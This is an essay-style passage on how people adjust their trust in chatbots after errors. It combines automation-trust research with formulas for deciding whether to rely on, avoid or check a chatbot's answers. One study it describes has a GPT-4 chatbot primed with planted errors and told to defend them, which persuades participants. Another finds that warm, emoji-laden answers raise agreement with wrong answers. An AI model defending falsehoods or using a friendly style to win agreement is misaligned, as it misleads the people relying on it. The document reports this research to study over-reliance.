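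They used these examples to predict reactions to 10,000 random pairs. On average, the predicted chance that someone would change their belief was 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. Both figures are probably too high, because the program had learned mostly from pairs chosen for their effect. But the gap between them, like the survey itself, suggests that people learn more from a model's failures than from its successes.

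In some of the predictions, a wrong answer in chemistry was likely to change people's expectations about a question on metabolism, whereas a right answer about a television sitcom did not change their expectations about arithmetic. A right answer to a basic question about colour had little influence on expectations about a hard chemistry question, but a wrong one had more. If most people reason like this, a false date about a piano maker would lead them to doubt other dates about piano makers, and perhaps other obscure facts, but probably not an answer about leases.

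In the betting game, however, errors in one subject also lowered trust in another. Dhuliawala and colleagues ran a version with two labelled types of question, mathematics and trivia, and gave participants confident errors in only one of them. Bets on that type fell by 0.94 cents. They fell by 0.53 cents, more than half as much, on the other type, where the system had made no confident errors.

The two results are compatible. The survey participants saw one answer from an unnamed, hypothetical model, while the bettors had just lost money on several confident answers from a system they had to keep dealing with. The bettors also had a reason to generalise, because they relied on the same percentage for both types of question, and if it was misleading in mathematics, it might well be misleading in trivia.

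Neither experiment reproduces Ines's habit. The bettors lost more trust on the type of question where they had seen the errors, but Ines still asks about pianos, where she saw hers, and avoids asking about leases, where she has seen none.

### Judging AI by what people find hard

People may also draw stronger conclusions from some errors than from others. Dreyfuss and Raux (*Human Learning about AI*, 2025) argue that we judge a machine's mistakes as if a person had made them. We doubt everything else an accountant does if they can't add two small numbers, but we are more forgiving if they get an obscure tax rule wrong.

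Some invented figures show why it is reasonable to lose more trust in a person after an error on an easy task than after one on a hard task. Suppose a good accountant gets the sum of two small numbers wrong 1% of the time and a bad one 20% of the time. On an obscure tax rule, the good one errs 40% of the time and the bad one 80%. If an accountant is equally likely to be good or bad, an error on the sum lowers the chance that the accountant is good from 50% to about 5%, while an error on the tax rule lowers it to 33%.

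This reasoning goes wrong with a machine whose difficulties differ from ours. Dreyfuss and Raux represent the mistake, which they call human projection, with the formula

perceived difficulty for AI = λ × difficulty for humans + (1 − λ) × actual difficulty for AI

where λ is between 0 and 1. At 0 a person knows exactly what the AI finds hard, and at 1 they assume that it finds the same things hard as people do.

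The researchers tested the idea with 414 mathematics questions from international school tests. A 2023 version of ChatGPT answered 82% of them correctly, compared with 67% for people, and did about equally well on questions people found easy and questions they found hard. But participants expected it to answer around 90% of the easiest questions correctly and only 65% of the hardest. That model is long out of date, but this doesn't matter much because the experiment tested people's expectations.

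The participants also lost more confidence in ChatGPT when it failed a question that people find easy, but the effect was fairly small. In one part of the experiment, they learned that ChatGPT had failed either an easy question or a hard one. On average, about 9% of people got the easy questions wrong, and about 77% got the hard ones wrong. The statistical estimate implies that failing an easy question lowered expectations of ChatGPT on another question by about five percentage points more than failing a hard one did.

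Dreyfuss and Raux followed this with a field experiment on Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData.org. Dewey matched each question to a human-checked answer, but it sometimes misinterpreted the question and chose the wrong one. The researchers found pairs of failures that parents had rated as equally useless but not equally reasonable. When a parent asked which brand of car seat to buy, for example, advice on where to install one would be useless but understandable, while equally useless advice on baby food would seem absurd.

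The 905 participants were parents or hoped to be. Each read three conversations in which Dewey had been useful, followed by two failures. One group saw reasonable failures and the other saw unreasonable ones. Participants' estimates of Dewey's accuracy fell by 80% more after the unreasonable failures than after the reasonable ones. Given a choice between a link to Dewey and a link to a collection of parenting articles, 39% of the group that had seen unreasonable failures chose Dewey, compared with 49% of the other group.

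Over the next three weeks, 1.3% of the first group and 3.3% of the second used it. That is about six and fifteen people, so the difference in use is much less certain than the difference in choices. Still, the experiment is unusual because it tracked people's use of a real chatbot after they saw an error.

Dewey's failures were easy to see because it answered the wrong question, whereas a hallucination typically answers the right question falsely. The date that Ines saw was a very reasonable error by the parents' standard, since a person might well misremember when a factory stopped making pianos. If only projection mattered, she would have lost less trust than someone who read in a search summary that microscopic bees power computers.

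### Why the diagram experiment found no difference

The diagram experiment tested a similar prediction and didn't confirm it. Half of the participants saw the tool fail on the simplest diagrams, and half on the most complex ones. The researchers expected the easy failures to lower bids more. The mean bid was $0.23 after easy failures and $0.25 after hard ones, and the difference was not statistically significant.

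This doesn't rule out projection. Given the reported standard error, the true difference could be as large as about three cents, which is also the difference between seeing one error and seeing three. Participants who had seen easy failures also reported a less favourable change in how useful they expected AI to be in general, and that difference was significant. They may have thought less of the tool but still bid nearly as much for it.

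Differences in the study designs could also matter. Before bidding, participants in the diagram experiment saw a summary of how often the tool had failed, so they had less need to judge its ability by the kind of mistake it made. The parents had no such figure. The diagram researchers suggest that people can accept an unfamiliar pattern of failure if it is clear enough.

Familiarity with AI may also reduce projection. Among participants who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI, those who saw five easy failures bid significantly less than those who saw five hard ones. Participants who followed AI more closely showed no such difference. This was an exploratory analysis of small groups and needs repeating, but people who know that AI can fail at simple things would plausibly be less surprised when it does.

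Dreyfuss and Raux prove that, in their model, someone who projects completely will never settle on using AI for one type of task and people for another, even if that would be best. If the AI does better than people at its task, the person concludes that it is more able in general and gives it the other task too, and if it does worse, they stop using it.

Their own experiment shows that many people don't go that far. Participants assigned 60 mathematics problems to either a person or an AI and learned the result each time. The AI was better at the hard problems and people were better at the easy ones. By the end, 55% correctly chose the AI only for the hard problems when the researchers named it Morgan and presented it as humanlike, compared with 73% when they presented it as a "black box". Only 117 people took part, and an earlier sample of 309 hadn't shown the same improvement, which the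 researchers attribute to participants misjudging which problems were hard for people.

Ines's division also differs from the one in the model, because she has never compared the chatbot's accuracy on pianos and on leases.

### From subjects people know to subjects they don't

People are most likely to notice errors in subjects they know. If they withdrew only from subjects in which they had noticed errors, they would stop asking about what they know best. Ines has instead kept asking about the subjects she knows best and stopped asking about everything else.

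The errors a person notices are a poor guide to where a chatbot errs most. Suppose Ines asked 50 questions about pianos and 50 about leases, and the chatbot got five of each wrong. If she noticed four of the piano errors and none of the lease errors, she would be right not to conclude that the chatbot is more reliable on leases, because the difference reflects how well she can spot errors on each subject.

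Her withdrawal makes more sense if one separates the chance that an answer is wrong from the chance that it is wrong and she misses the mistake:

chance of an uncaught error = error rate × (1 − share of errors caught)

She might have thought the chatbot was wrong 2% of the time before the false date and 10% afterwards, on every subject. If she believes she catches eight in ten errors about pianos but only one in ten about leases, the chance of an uncaught error rises from 0.4% to 2% for pianos and from 1.8% to 9% for leases. The added risk is more than four times as large for leases, so she can reasonably become more worried about them without thinking the chatbot is any worse at leases than at pianos.

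This argument holds only if Ines is right that she catches many more errors about pianos, and that an error about pianos is evidence of how reliable the chatbot is about leases. She could be wrong about either.

An error on one subject is evidence about another if the same cause could affect both. If the chatbot got the date wrong because little had been written about the factory, it could make the same kind of mistake about an obscure local rule on rented homes, but the false date is weak evidence about ordinary tenancy law. If the chatbot misunderstood the question or relied on a bad search result, the error could be evidence about very different subjects. Ines usually can't tell which happened, since a false date looks the same in each case.

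How much one error should change her mind also depends on how many answers she has checked. If she had checked 40 answers about pianos and this was the first false one, the chatbot's record would still be 39 out of 40, and raising her estimate from 2% to 10% would be an overreaction. If she had checked only two, she would have learned a good deal from the error. If she had assumed that chatbots don't make things up, a single false date would prove her wrong, but she still wouldn't know how often they do it.

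The experiments are weak evidence about this situation because they gave participants information that chatbot users often lack. The bettors learned after every question whether the system had been right, and the people who assigned mathematics problems saw each result. Ines knew that the date was false only because she had the piano in her workshop. The experiments therefore probably overstate how much trust a chatbot loses for each error it makes, since many of its errors go unnoticed. They may also overstate how easily trust recovers, since participants saw the system's later successes.

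When people don't notice the errors, their confidence can even rise. PCWPlus' *A téves AI-tanácsoktól háromszor pontatlanabbak lettek az emberek*, a Hungarian news article from July 2026, reports on five experiments by Chiara Marcoccia, Walter Quattrociocchi and Valerio Capraro with 3,132 participants. They answered difficult questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's shirts in *Bend It Like Beckham*. When an AI gave them wrong advice, participants answered correctly a third as often and were more than twice as confident in their answers.

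## Is it disuse to keep a chatbot for what one can check?

Avoiding a chatbot is disuse only if relying on it would have served the person better than what they did instead. Ines may search the web, ask the pharmacist or do nothing, so depending on which she does, not asking the chatbot may be disuse or may be sensible.

Under the definition from Dzindolet and colleagues, comparing how often each source is right is enough only if every mistake does the same harm. A wrong answer about the notice period in her lease could cost Ines a month's rent, while a right one might only save her an hour. A fuller comparison needs six quantities:

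- p, the chance that the chatbot's answer is right
- B, the benefit of acting on a right answer
- L, the loss from acting on a wrong one
- F, the value of the fallback, allowing for its own mistakes and the time it takes
- c, the cost of checking an answer
- d, the share of wrong answers that checking catches

B, L, F and c must be in the same unit, such as pounds or hours. If Ines acts on the chatbot's answers without checking them, the average result is

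relying = pB − (1 − p)L

If she avoids the chatbot, she gets F.

Suppose that for a question about her lease B is 10, L is 40 and F is 4. Relying is then worth 50p − 40, which is more than 4 only if p is above 0.88. If the chatbot is right 85% of the time, relying is worth 2.5 and Ines does better to avoid it. If it is right 95% of the time, relying is worth 7.5 and avoiding it is disuse. More generally, relying beats the fallback when

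p > (F + L) / (B + L)

The accuracy that the chatbot needs depends heavily on the stakes and on the fallback. In this table B is still 10:

| Loss from a wrong answer | Fallback worth 0 (dropping the question) | Fallback worth 4 (a web search) | Fallback worth 8 (a free expert) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33.3% | 60.0% | 86.7% |
| 40 | 80.0% | 88.0% | 96.0% |
| 400 | 97.6% | 98.5% | 99.5% |

A chatbot that is right 90% of the time is accurate enough in five of these nine cases. Someone who saw only that Ines had stopped asking could not tell which case she was in.

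Ines doesn't know p either. Because the value of relying on the chatbot rises in a straight line with p, she can use the average of her guesses. If she thinks it is equally likely to be right 80% or 98% of the time, she should treat it as right 89% of the time, which is just enough to justify relying on it in the lease example. If her estimate is too low, her avoidance may be disuse even though she reasoned well from what she knew.

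### Checking as a third option

Ines can also ask the chatbot and check what it tells her. If she uses her fallback whenever she catches a wrong answer, the average result is

checking = pB − c − (1 − p)(1 − d)L + (1 − p)dF

She gains B from each right answer, loses L on each wrong answer she misses and gets F for each wrong answer she catches. She also loses c every time. The formula is for a user who never rejects a right answer.

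Suppose that a check costs 1 and catches 80% of errors. The options in the lease example then compare as follows:

| What Ines does | Chatbot right 85% of the time | Chatbot right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Relies without checking | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| Avoids the chatbot | 4 | 4 |
| Checks and catches 80% of errors | 6.78 | 8.26 |
| Checks and catches none | 1.5 | 6.5 |

Checking that catches 80% of errors is the best choice in both columns. At 85% accuracy, avoiding the chatbot was better than trusting it blindly, but avoiding it is disuse for someone who can check this well. If Ines can't catch any errors, checking only wastes her time, so her choice is between relying on the chatbot and avoiding it.

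She doesn't need to be very good at checking for it to pay. At 85% accuracy, checking beats avoiding if it catches more than about 38% of errors. At 95%, relying already beats avoiding, and checking improves on relying only if it catches more than about 45%. Compared with relying, each error she catches saves her the loss and gives her the fallback's value, so checking is worth its cost when

(1 − p) × d × (L + F) > c

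With these values, someone who catches 80% of errors should stop checking once the chatbot is right more than about 97% of the time, because errors are then too rare to justify the effort.

People seem to check more when they feel more is at stake. Wiczorek and Meyer (2016), in *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications*, showed 72 students blurry pictures of nine digits for one second each. The students had to say whether a 3 was among the digits, with help from an automated system that made mistakes. They won 10 points for a right answer and lost 10 for a wrong one, but they could give up 2 points to look again for three seconds. Turning a wrong answer into a right one was worth 20 points, so a second look increased their expected score if it raised their chance of being right by more than 10 percentage points.

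Some students were told that they were screening for cancer, and others that they were sorting two types of tissue. The cancer group looked again more often, although the points were the same for both groups. The difference appeared mainly among students whose system tended to give false alarms. Wiczorek and Meyer also cite earlier experiments in which people who could cross-check unreliable alarms did so for most of them instead of ignoring them. Some apparent disuse may therefore occur because people have no easy way to check.

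### False alarms as a cause of disuse

Parasuraman and Riley held that false alarms often occur because designers overlook the base rate, or how common the hazard is. Even if a detector performs well in tests, most of its alarms can be false when the hazard is rare.

Suppose that a detector has 99% sensitivity, meaning that it sounds in 99% of the cases where the hazard is present. It also sounds in 5% of the cases where there is no hazard. If the hazard occurs once in 1,000 cases, then 100,000 cases will on average look like this:

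| | Hazard | No hazard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 99 | 4,995 | 5,094 |
| Silence | 1 | 94,905 | 94,906 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only 99 of the 5,094 alarms are true, or about 2%. The general formula is

chance that an alarm is true = (s × b) / (s × b + f × (1 − b))

where s is the sensitivity, b the base rate and f the share of safe cases that set off the alarm. The detector gives the right signal in 95% of all cases, and its silence is almost perfectly reliable, but an operator who runs to every alarm will find nothing 98% of the time. If the hazard occurred in one case in ten, the same detector would be right in 69% of its alarms.

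Designers often accept false alarms because they expect a missed hazard to do more harm. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007) reports that well over half the alarms may be false in some systems that warn air traffic controllers of conflicts between aircraft. *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* (Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba, 1997) notes that practical constraints make perfect detection hard to achieve in cars, even with reliable, low-cost radar.

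Ignoring these alarms isn't necessarily disuse. If 2% of alarms are true, responding is worthwhile only when the harm it could prevent is more than about 50 times as great as the disruption it causes. Leaving a hotel when the fire alarm sounds easily meets this standard, but halting a production line for every warning may not. Frequent false alarms can explain why operators stop responding, but judging whether they are wrong to stop also requires weighing the possible harm against the disruption.

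False alarms do not always make people perform worse. Wickens and Colcombe had student pilots do a tracking task, similar to controlling an aircraft, while they watched a display for conflicts with other traffic. The pilots followed the alert less readily when it gave four false alarms for every miss than when it gave equal numbers of each, but they judged conflicts more accurately and tracked better.

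*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) found more harm with a much less accurate aid. Thirty-two students did a tracking task while watching a gauge for faults. One group had no aid and another had a perfect one. A third group's aid sounded for all 40 faults but also on 32 of the 40 trials without a fault. The last group's aid never gave a false alarm but missed 32 of the 40 faults.

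The students whose aid gave false alarms were worse at telling faults from normal readings than those with no aid, and also worse than those whose aid missed most faults. Their tracking suffered too, even when no alarm was sounding. Dixon and colleagues infer that they were watching the gauge themselves. They didn't need to, because their aid had never missed a fault. This is a fairly clear case of disuse, because students who had learned to doubt the alarms also doubted the aid when it was silent.

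### What carries over to chatbots

Ines resembles the students who doubted their aid when it was silent, because she avoids asking the chatbot about leases even though she has seen no errors there. But the students' aid was always right when silent, whereas Ines doesn't know how often the chatbot is right about leases.

Base-rate arithmetic applies when someone uses a chatbot to look for problems. Suppose Ines asked whether pairs of medicines were dangerous together, one pair in 1,000 was dangerous, and the chatbot was as accurate as the detector above. About 98% of its warnings would be false, but its reassurances would almost always be right. Her rule of avoiding the whole subject doesn't account for this difference. She could instead treat a warning as a reason to ring the pharmacist, which takes little effort.

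It also applies to Ines's own checking, since she is trying to detect the chatbot's errors. Suppose she catches 80% of wrong answers but also rejects 5% of right ones. If the chatbot is right 85% of the time, about a quarter of the answers she rejects will be right. If it is right 95% of the time, more than half will be. She loses B − F, or 6 in the lease example, for each right answer she rejects. At 95% accuracy, this lowers the value of checking from 8.26 to about 7.98, still above the 7.5 she would get by relying. If she rejected 20% of right answers, checking would be worth only 7.12, and she would do better not to check.

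Hallucinations differ from false alarms in other ways. People usually find out that an alarm was false, because somebody goes to look and finds no fire. Operators therefore learn through their work how often an alarm is wrong, while chatbot users learn only about the errors they notice. Alarms also interrupt people, and an operator may disable one just to stop the interruptions. A chatbot responds when someone prompts it, so fatigue from interruptions can't explain why people avoid it.

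The errors also have different causes. When a hazard is rare, most alarms can be false, and designers who neglect the base rate overlook this. Ordinary factual questions have no equivalent, so base-rate neglect does not explain why chatbots hallucinate. The closest parallel is the choice of an alarm's threshold. Developers can make a model more willing to answer when uncertain, which produces more false statements, or more willing to decline, which withholds more right answers. Alarm designers face a similar trade-off between false alarms and misses.

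### Trust and confidence in one's own skill

John Lee and Neville Moray's experiments with the simulated orange juice plant suggested that people rely on automation when they trust it more than their own skill. Lee and See report that operators tended to choose manual control when they had high self-confidence and low trust, and automation when they had low self-confidence.

Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, tested how well this explained the use of the plant's three automatic controllers. A statistical model based on trust, self-confidence and each operator's own bias accounted for 60.9% to 86.5% of the variation in use. The fit is close, but the biases contributed to it, so the figures don't show how much trust and self-confidence explain by themselves.

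The rule also failed in some conditions. *Operators' reliance on automation during the control of a semi-automatic process* (Lee and Moray, 1992) describes disturbances that impaired operators' ability to run the plant manually. Very few operators switched to automatic control, even when staying with manual led to a catastrophic failure. But operators did switch to manual when faults made automatic control impossible.

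Other studies support the rule. Lee and See describe one in which a navigation aid's mistakes reduced trust and reliance more among drivers in a familiar city, who were confident of finding their own way, than among drivers in an unfamiliar one. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of experiments on decisions made with AI, reports that people who lack expertise in a task tend to rely on AI more, especially as the task gets harder.

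If Ines followed this rule, she would reverse what she does now. She would trust herself on pianos, because she knows them well, and ask the chatbot about her lease instead, since she knows little about tenancy law.

One way to explain the difference is to separate skill at a task, the ability to produce an answer, from skill at checking, the ability to recognise a wrong one. Lee asked operators about their confidence in manual control, which is skill at the task. In the formulas above, skill at the task raises F, because someone who can answer a question unaided has a good fallback, while skill at checking raises d.

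People who can check an answer can often come up with it themselves, but not always. Ines might forget the title of a waltz but be able to check a suggested title at once by playing the first few bars. She might not think of a dish that uses up cold rice and leeks but would still notice if the recipe called for a cup of salt. In such cases she gains a lot by asking and risks little, so restricted use works well.

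Keeping a chatbot for what one can check works less well for simple facts. Ines caught the false date only because she knew of a later piano. If she can answer a question reliably herself, F may be 9 instead of 4. With the chatbot right 85% of the time and the other values as before, asking and checking would be worth 7.38, which is less than 9, so she would do better not to ask.

The separation explains why Ines still asks the chatbot about pianos, but not why she avoids asking it about leases, where she has little skill of her own. The plant's operators could choose only between the machine and themselves, whereas Ines can also search the web or call someone who knows more than she does. The rule fits her better if it compares her trust in the chatbot with her confidence in the best alternative, which may not be her own skill.

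Whether to rely on a chatbot also depends on the stakes. The participant in the German-language survey who relied on ChatGPT for everyday purchases behaved much as Lee and Moray's rule predicts, but distrusted it on important questions outside their own knowledge. This is consistent with the formulas. A person with a poor fallback gains by relying on a fairly accurate chatbot without checking when a mistake would have minor consequences, but if the consequences would be serious, they need a very accurate chatbot, a good way to check or somebody else to ask.

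This resolves the apparent contradiction, but no one has shown that people like Ines think this way. A better test would be to use questions on which the two skills differ and see which skill predicts whether people consult the chatbot. In Lee's fourth experiment with the plant, operators monitored automation more often when they didn't trust it, which hints that distrust can lead to checking.

People also misjudge both the reliability of automation and their own. Before working with the soldier detector described by Dzindolet and colleagues, participants were told that neither it nor another person was perfect. They expected the detector to make about 14 errors in 200 slides and another person to make about 46. Lee and See suggest that discovering a machine is imperfect can lead to disuse when people expect it to be nearly perfect. They also cite an experiment in which people had more confidence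 in themselves than in automation that was based on their own behaviour and performed exactly as well.

### Measuring both kinds of mistake

A count of how often someone follows a chatbot can't show whether they rely on it too much or too little. Reliance is appropriate when a person accepts right advice and rejects wrong advice, so a measure has to count mistakes in both directions, as in the soldier experiment:

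- over-reliance = wrong answers accepted / all wrong answers received
- under-reliance = right answers rejected / all right answers received

Someone who accepts every answer scores 100% for over-reliance and 0% for under-reliance, and someone who rejects every answer has the opposite scores. If researchers counted only the wrong answers people accepted, they would have to conclude that rejecting every answer was ideal.

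These measures don't show whether the advice changed anyone's mind, because a person who accepts a wrong answer may have believed it already. Ten of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed deal with this by using an approach from Max Schemmer and colleagues. Participants answer a question, see the AI's advice, and then give a final answer. The researchers look at the cases in which exactly one of the two was right at first:

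- relative AI reliance = switches to the AI's right answer / cases where the person was wrong and the AI right
- relative self-reliance = right answers the person kept / cases where the person was right and the AI wrong

Suppose Ines answered 100 questions about leases before seeing the chatbot's answers. In 40 cases she was wrong and the chatbot was right, and she switched to its answer in 30 of them, so her relative AI reliance would be 75%. In another ten cases she was right and the chatbot was wrong, and she kept her own answer in four, so her relative self-reliance would be 40%. She would have rejected ten of the chatbot's right answers and accepted six of its wrong ones.

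Which of these mistakes matters more depends on how much harm each does. In the earlier lease example, accepting a wrong answer leaves Ines 44 worse off than using her fallback (L + F), while rejecting a right one leaves her only 6 worse off than accepting it (B − F). She could reject seven right answers to avoid one wrong one and still be better off. A researcher who gave both mistakes equal weight might call those rejections under-reliance, although they would be sensible.

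The measures also leave out restricted use. Participants in these experiments receive advice on every question they are given, but Ines never asks the chatbot about her lease. A log of her conversations would therefore contain no answers about leases for her to wrongly accept or reject. To measure her disuse, researchers would need to collect the questions she took elsewhere, put them to the chatbot, and compare its answers with the ones she got. They would also need participants with a real stake in the answers. Participants were novices in 20 of the 22 studies, and seven studies used a simulated AI.

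### Are trust and complacency folk models?

Some critics doubt that concepts such as trust explain behaviour at all. In *Human factors and folk models*, Dekker and Hollnagel (2004) argue that human factors research relies on folk models, everyday ideas about the mind that researchers treat as scientific explanations. Their main example is complacency, a lack of suspicion that supposedly leads people to stop watching a machine closely.

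Dekker and Hollnagel object to such concepts because researchers replace one label with another instead of breaking it down into things they can measure, no evidence can prove the concepts false, and people apply them to situations they were never meant to describe. If an investigator says that a crew missed a fault because of complacency, and the only sign of complacency is the missed fault, the explanation is circular. It would be just as circular to say that Ines avoids the chatbot because she distrusts it, if the only evidence of distrust were that she avoids it. Dekker and Hollnagel propose that researchers pay less attention to inferred states of mind and more to how people perform.

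Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied in 2008, defending the concepts of trust, mental workload and situation awareness, which is a person's grasp of what is happening around them. They pointed to a large body of experiments and argued that researchers can measure these concepts through behaviour, physical responses and people's own ratings. They also maintained that the concepts are distinct from performance and that evidence can prove them false.

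The reply is convincing on trust, because whether trust predicts behaviour can be tested. Lee asked operators to rate their trust and separately recorded which controllers they used, so the two could have turned out to be unrelated. Some studies in Parasuraman and Riley's review did find no relation between attitudes and reliance.

The concept of complacency has held up less well. Lee and See describe an experiment in which people who scored high on a complacency questionnaire detected 53.4% of automation failures, compared with 18.7% for people who scored low, the opposite of what the name suggests. They propose that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what a machine can do. That may be true, but if researchers can reinterpret such a result so easily, Dekker and Hollnagel have reason to ask what would count as evidence against the concept.

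Complacency, like disuse, has to be judged against a standard. Lee and See cite Moray's argument that someone who rarely looks at a reliable machine may be monitoring it optimally, because looking takes effort and failures are rare. If so, a person could miss an occasional failure while following a good policy.

Disuse is less open to these charges if it is defined by comparing outcomes, because the label then implies nothing about anyone's state of mind. Ines could rebut the accusation by showing that the chatbot was right less often than the threshold. But calling her avoidance disuse without estimating the chatbot's accuracy or the value of her fallback only expresses disapproval. Hollnagel and Dekker later extended their criticism in *The ironies of ‘human factors’* (2024) to the field's habit of treating people's variability as a liability, even though systems often work only because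 people adapt.

### When restricted use is disuse

Ines has the strongest case for avoiding the chatbot when she has a question about her mother's tablets, because a mistake could do serious harm and the pharmacist is free and knowledgeable. If L is 400 and F is 8, avoiding the chatbot is disuse only if it is right more than 99.5% of the time and she has no good way to check its answers.

Her web searches about the lease are less clear-cut. If she can't check the chatbot's answers, she is right to avoid it at 85% accuracy but wrong to avoid it at 95%. Dropping questions altogether is harder to justify. If her fallback is worth nothing, she is better off relying on the chatbot once it is right more than 80% of the time, so at 85% her avoidance is disuse even if she can't catch any errors. Dropping a question can also leave her worse off, for example if she never finds out that she could have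 recovered her deposit. F is then negative, and the accuracy at which she should rely on the chatbot is even lower.

Ines may also be able to check more than she thinks. She knows little about tenancy law, but if the chatbot says she must give two months' notice, she can look for the clause in her lease. If such checks catch 80% of errors and the chatbot is right 85% of the time, using it and checking its answers is better than avoiding it as long as checking costs less than 3.78. Avoiding the whole subject because she doesn't know the law would be disuse.

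She should keep asking the chatbot about pianos only if she catches its errors there. Suppose it is right about pianos 85% of the time and the other values are the same as in the lease example. If she catches 80% of its errors, checking is worth 6.78 and she should keep asking. If she catches only 20%, checking is worth 2.82, less than the 4 she would get from a web search, and she would be misusing the chatbot in the subject where she feels safest.

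## Do people catch errors in subjects they know?

Restricting her use of the chatbot protects Ines only if she catches its errors about pianos. To do that, she has to suspect a false answer, check it, recognise the mistake and act on what she finds. Knowing a subject helps with some of these steps, but people also accept false answers they could have rejected.

### Doubting, checking and relying

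*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews research on whether people notice false answers while using AI for a task. It distinguishes scepticism, which is recognising that an answer may be wrong or need checking, from verification and reliance. It also distinguishes attempted from successful verification. A person can doubt an answer and use it anyway, check it and miss the error, or reject it without checking.

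For someone who checks only when in doubt, the share of errors caught is a product:

share caught = P(doubts) × P(checks | doubts) × P(finds the error | checks) × P(acts on it | finds it)

If Ines succeeded at each step 80% of the time, she would catch only 41% of errors. That would barely be enough in the lease example, where the chatbot was right 85% of the time and checking had to catch about 38% of errors to be better than avoiding the chatbot.

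Blanchard and colleagues describe two sources of doubt. People may doubt an answer because it is implausible or contradicts something they know, as the false date did for Ines. They may also doubt it because they know that type of content, such as medical guidance or citations, is risky, which is why Ines avoids using chatbots for leases and tablets. None of the studies in the review compared risky with less risky content, so they can't show that people examine answers more closely in subjects they consider risky.

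Of the 18 studies the review classifies, ten examined only reliance, six examined reliance and verification, and two examined reliance and scepticism. None examined all three. When participants in these studies accept a false answer, it is often unclear whether they never doubted it or checked it and missed the mistake.

### What people did with planted errors

In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recruited 77 participants from two universities, with an average age of 22. They planted errors in the answers of a GPT-4 chatbot and instructed it to defend them if anyone objected. They recorded what participants accepted and logged their clicks, scrolling, typing, copying and pasting.

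| Task (15 minutes each) | What participants could check against | Planted errors |
|---|---|---|
| Rank 15 items for survival on the moon or in a desert | Their own general knowledge | A false order of importance |
| Summarise a 700-word article on sneezing | The article | 11 altered facts |
| Plan a trip to Copenhagen | The web | 20 false details, such as wrong admission prices |

Participants did the ranking task once with the chatbot and once without it. The score was the average distance between their ranking and the experts':

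score = (1/N) × Σ |expert's rank − participant's rank|

In the moon scenario, for example, experts ranked a box of matches last. In a pilot study, people ranked it about 11th on average without help. The chatbot ranked it third, with the explanation that matches were crucial because oxygen was limited. Participants scored significantly worse with the chatbot than without it in both the moon and desert scenarios, so some of them must have given up better judgements of their own.

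Liu and colleagues then looked for behaviour associated with how many errors people accepted. In the trip-planning task, people who relied too heavily on the chatbot often copied and pasted text five or six times a minute, usually in whole paragraphs, and didn't edit it. More careful participants pasted less and often revised what they pasted. In the summary task, careful participants tended to read the article before turning to the chatbot. Several of the others gave the whole article to the chatbot and only skimmed its summary, although every planted error contradicted a text they had in front of them.

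Nine participants in the ranking task paused and then questioned the chatbot, but still tended to adopt its ranking. One asked, "But there is no air on the moon?" Another discussed a disagreement with the chatbot and reported that "it convinced me". These participants doubted the answer but checked it by asking the system that had produced it. Liu and colleagues note that the participants didn't look for outside evidence, though the task didn't allow them to.

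The experiment probably makes people look more gullible than they usually are. Participants had instructions to use the chatbot and too little time to do without it. The chatbot also always defended its errors, which made it harder to resist than one that sometimes corrects itself. And most people know that matches need oxygen, but few are experts on survival, so the results don't show how well experts catch errors in their own fields.

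### Who decides to check

In Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), *The Decision to Verify*, 199 people answered six multiple-choice questions about finance, geography, law and biology. One question was which animals other than primates were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. Participants saw a chatbot's answer to each question, and three of the six answers were wrong. They could then question the chatbot, search the web or use any other source, while a browser extension recorded the pages they opened.

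Eighty-two participants opened at least one website that wasn't an AI tool for every question, 63 never did, and 54 did so for only some questions. Afterwards, 115 participants said they checked under certain conditions. Some of them may have checked with another AI tool, but the difference suggests that people are less selective than they think.

In the researchers' statistical models, the decision to check varied greatly between people and hardly at all between questions. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to open other websites. If this held for Ines, she might check answers about pianos and leases equally often. But nearly all participants found all six topics unfamiliar, so they had little reason to treat the questions differently.

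When the chatbot was wrong, people who felt more familiar with the topic tended to do worse. Each additional standard deviation of familiarity was associated with about 36% lower odds of choosing the right answer and about 52% higher odds of agreeing with the chatbot. For someone with a 50% chance of being right, 36% lower odds would mean about a 39% chance.

This is a reason to be careful about trusting one's sense of a subject, but it is weak evidence about experts. Average familiarity with the questions ranged from 1.7 to 2.3 on a scale from 1 to 7, so the study mostly compared people who knew almost nothing with people who felt they knew slightly more. Participants also rated their familiarity after answering, when the chatbot's answer may already have made the topic feel familiar.

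Two other results show why it helps to separate checking from reliance. Participants who knew terms such as "token" and "hallucination" were more accurate when the chatbot was wrong, although they were no more likely to check. They may have been better at judging what they found. Participants who saw answers in a warm style, with emojis and friendly remarks, had about twice the odds of agreeing with a wrong answer as those who saw neutral answers, but warmth had no significant effect on whether they checked.

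### What an expert can recognise

Illingworth (2026), in *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, describes catching a chatbot's errors about a very familiar subject. In April 2026, Sam Illingworth asked Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to summarise a paper by Illingworth and Kirsten Jack. According to the summary, the paper had proved that poetry boosts memory by 27%. The paper was a qualitative study of poems about environmental change, written in workshops with community groups in Manchester and Bristol. It didn't examine memory or contain the 27% figure. The summary also gave the wrong year.

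Illingworth noticed the invented result only because the summary was of Illingworth's own paper, and writes that with someone else's paper there would have been no way to tell from the summary alone. Knowing the field might not have been enough, since another researcher on poetry and science could have found the result surprising but believable.

Ines was lucky in the same way, because she had a later piano in her workshop. If the chatbot had said 1961 when the right year was 1964, her 1958 grand would not have contradicted it, and she would have missed the error despite knowing just as much about pianos.

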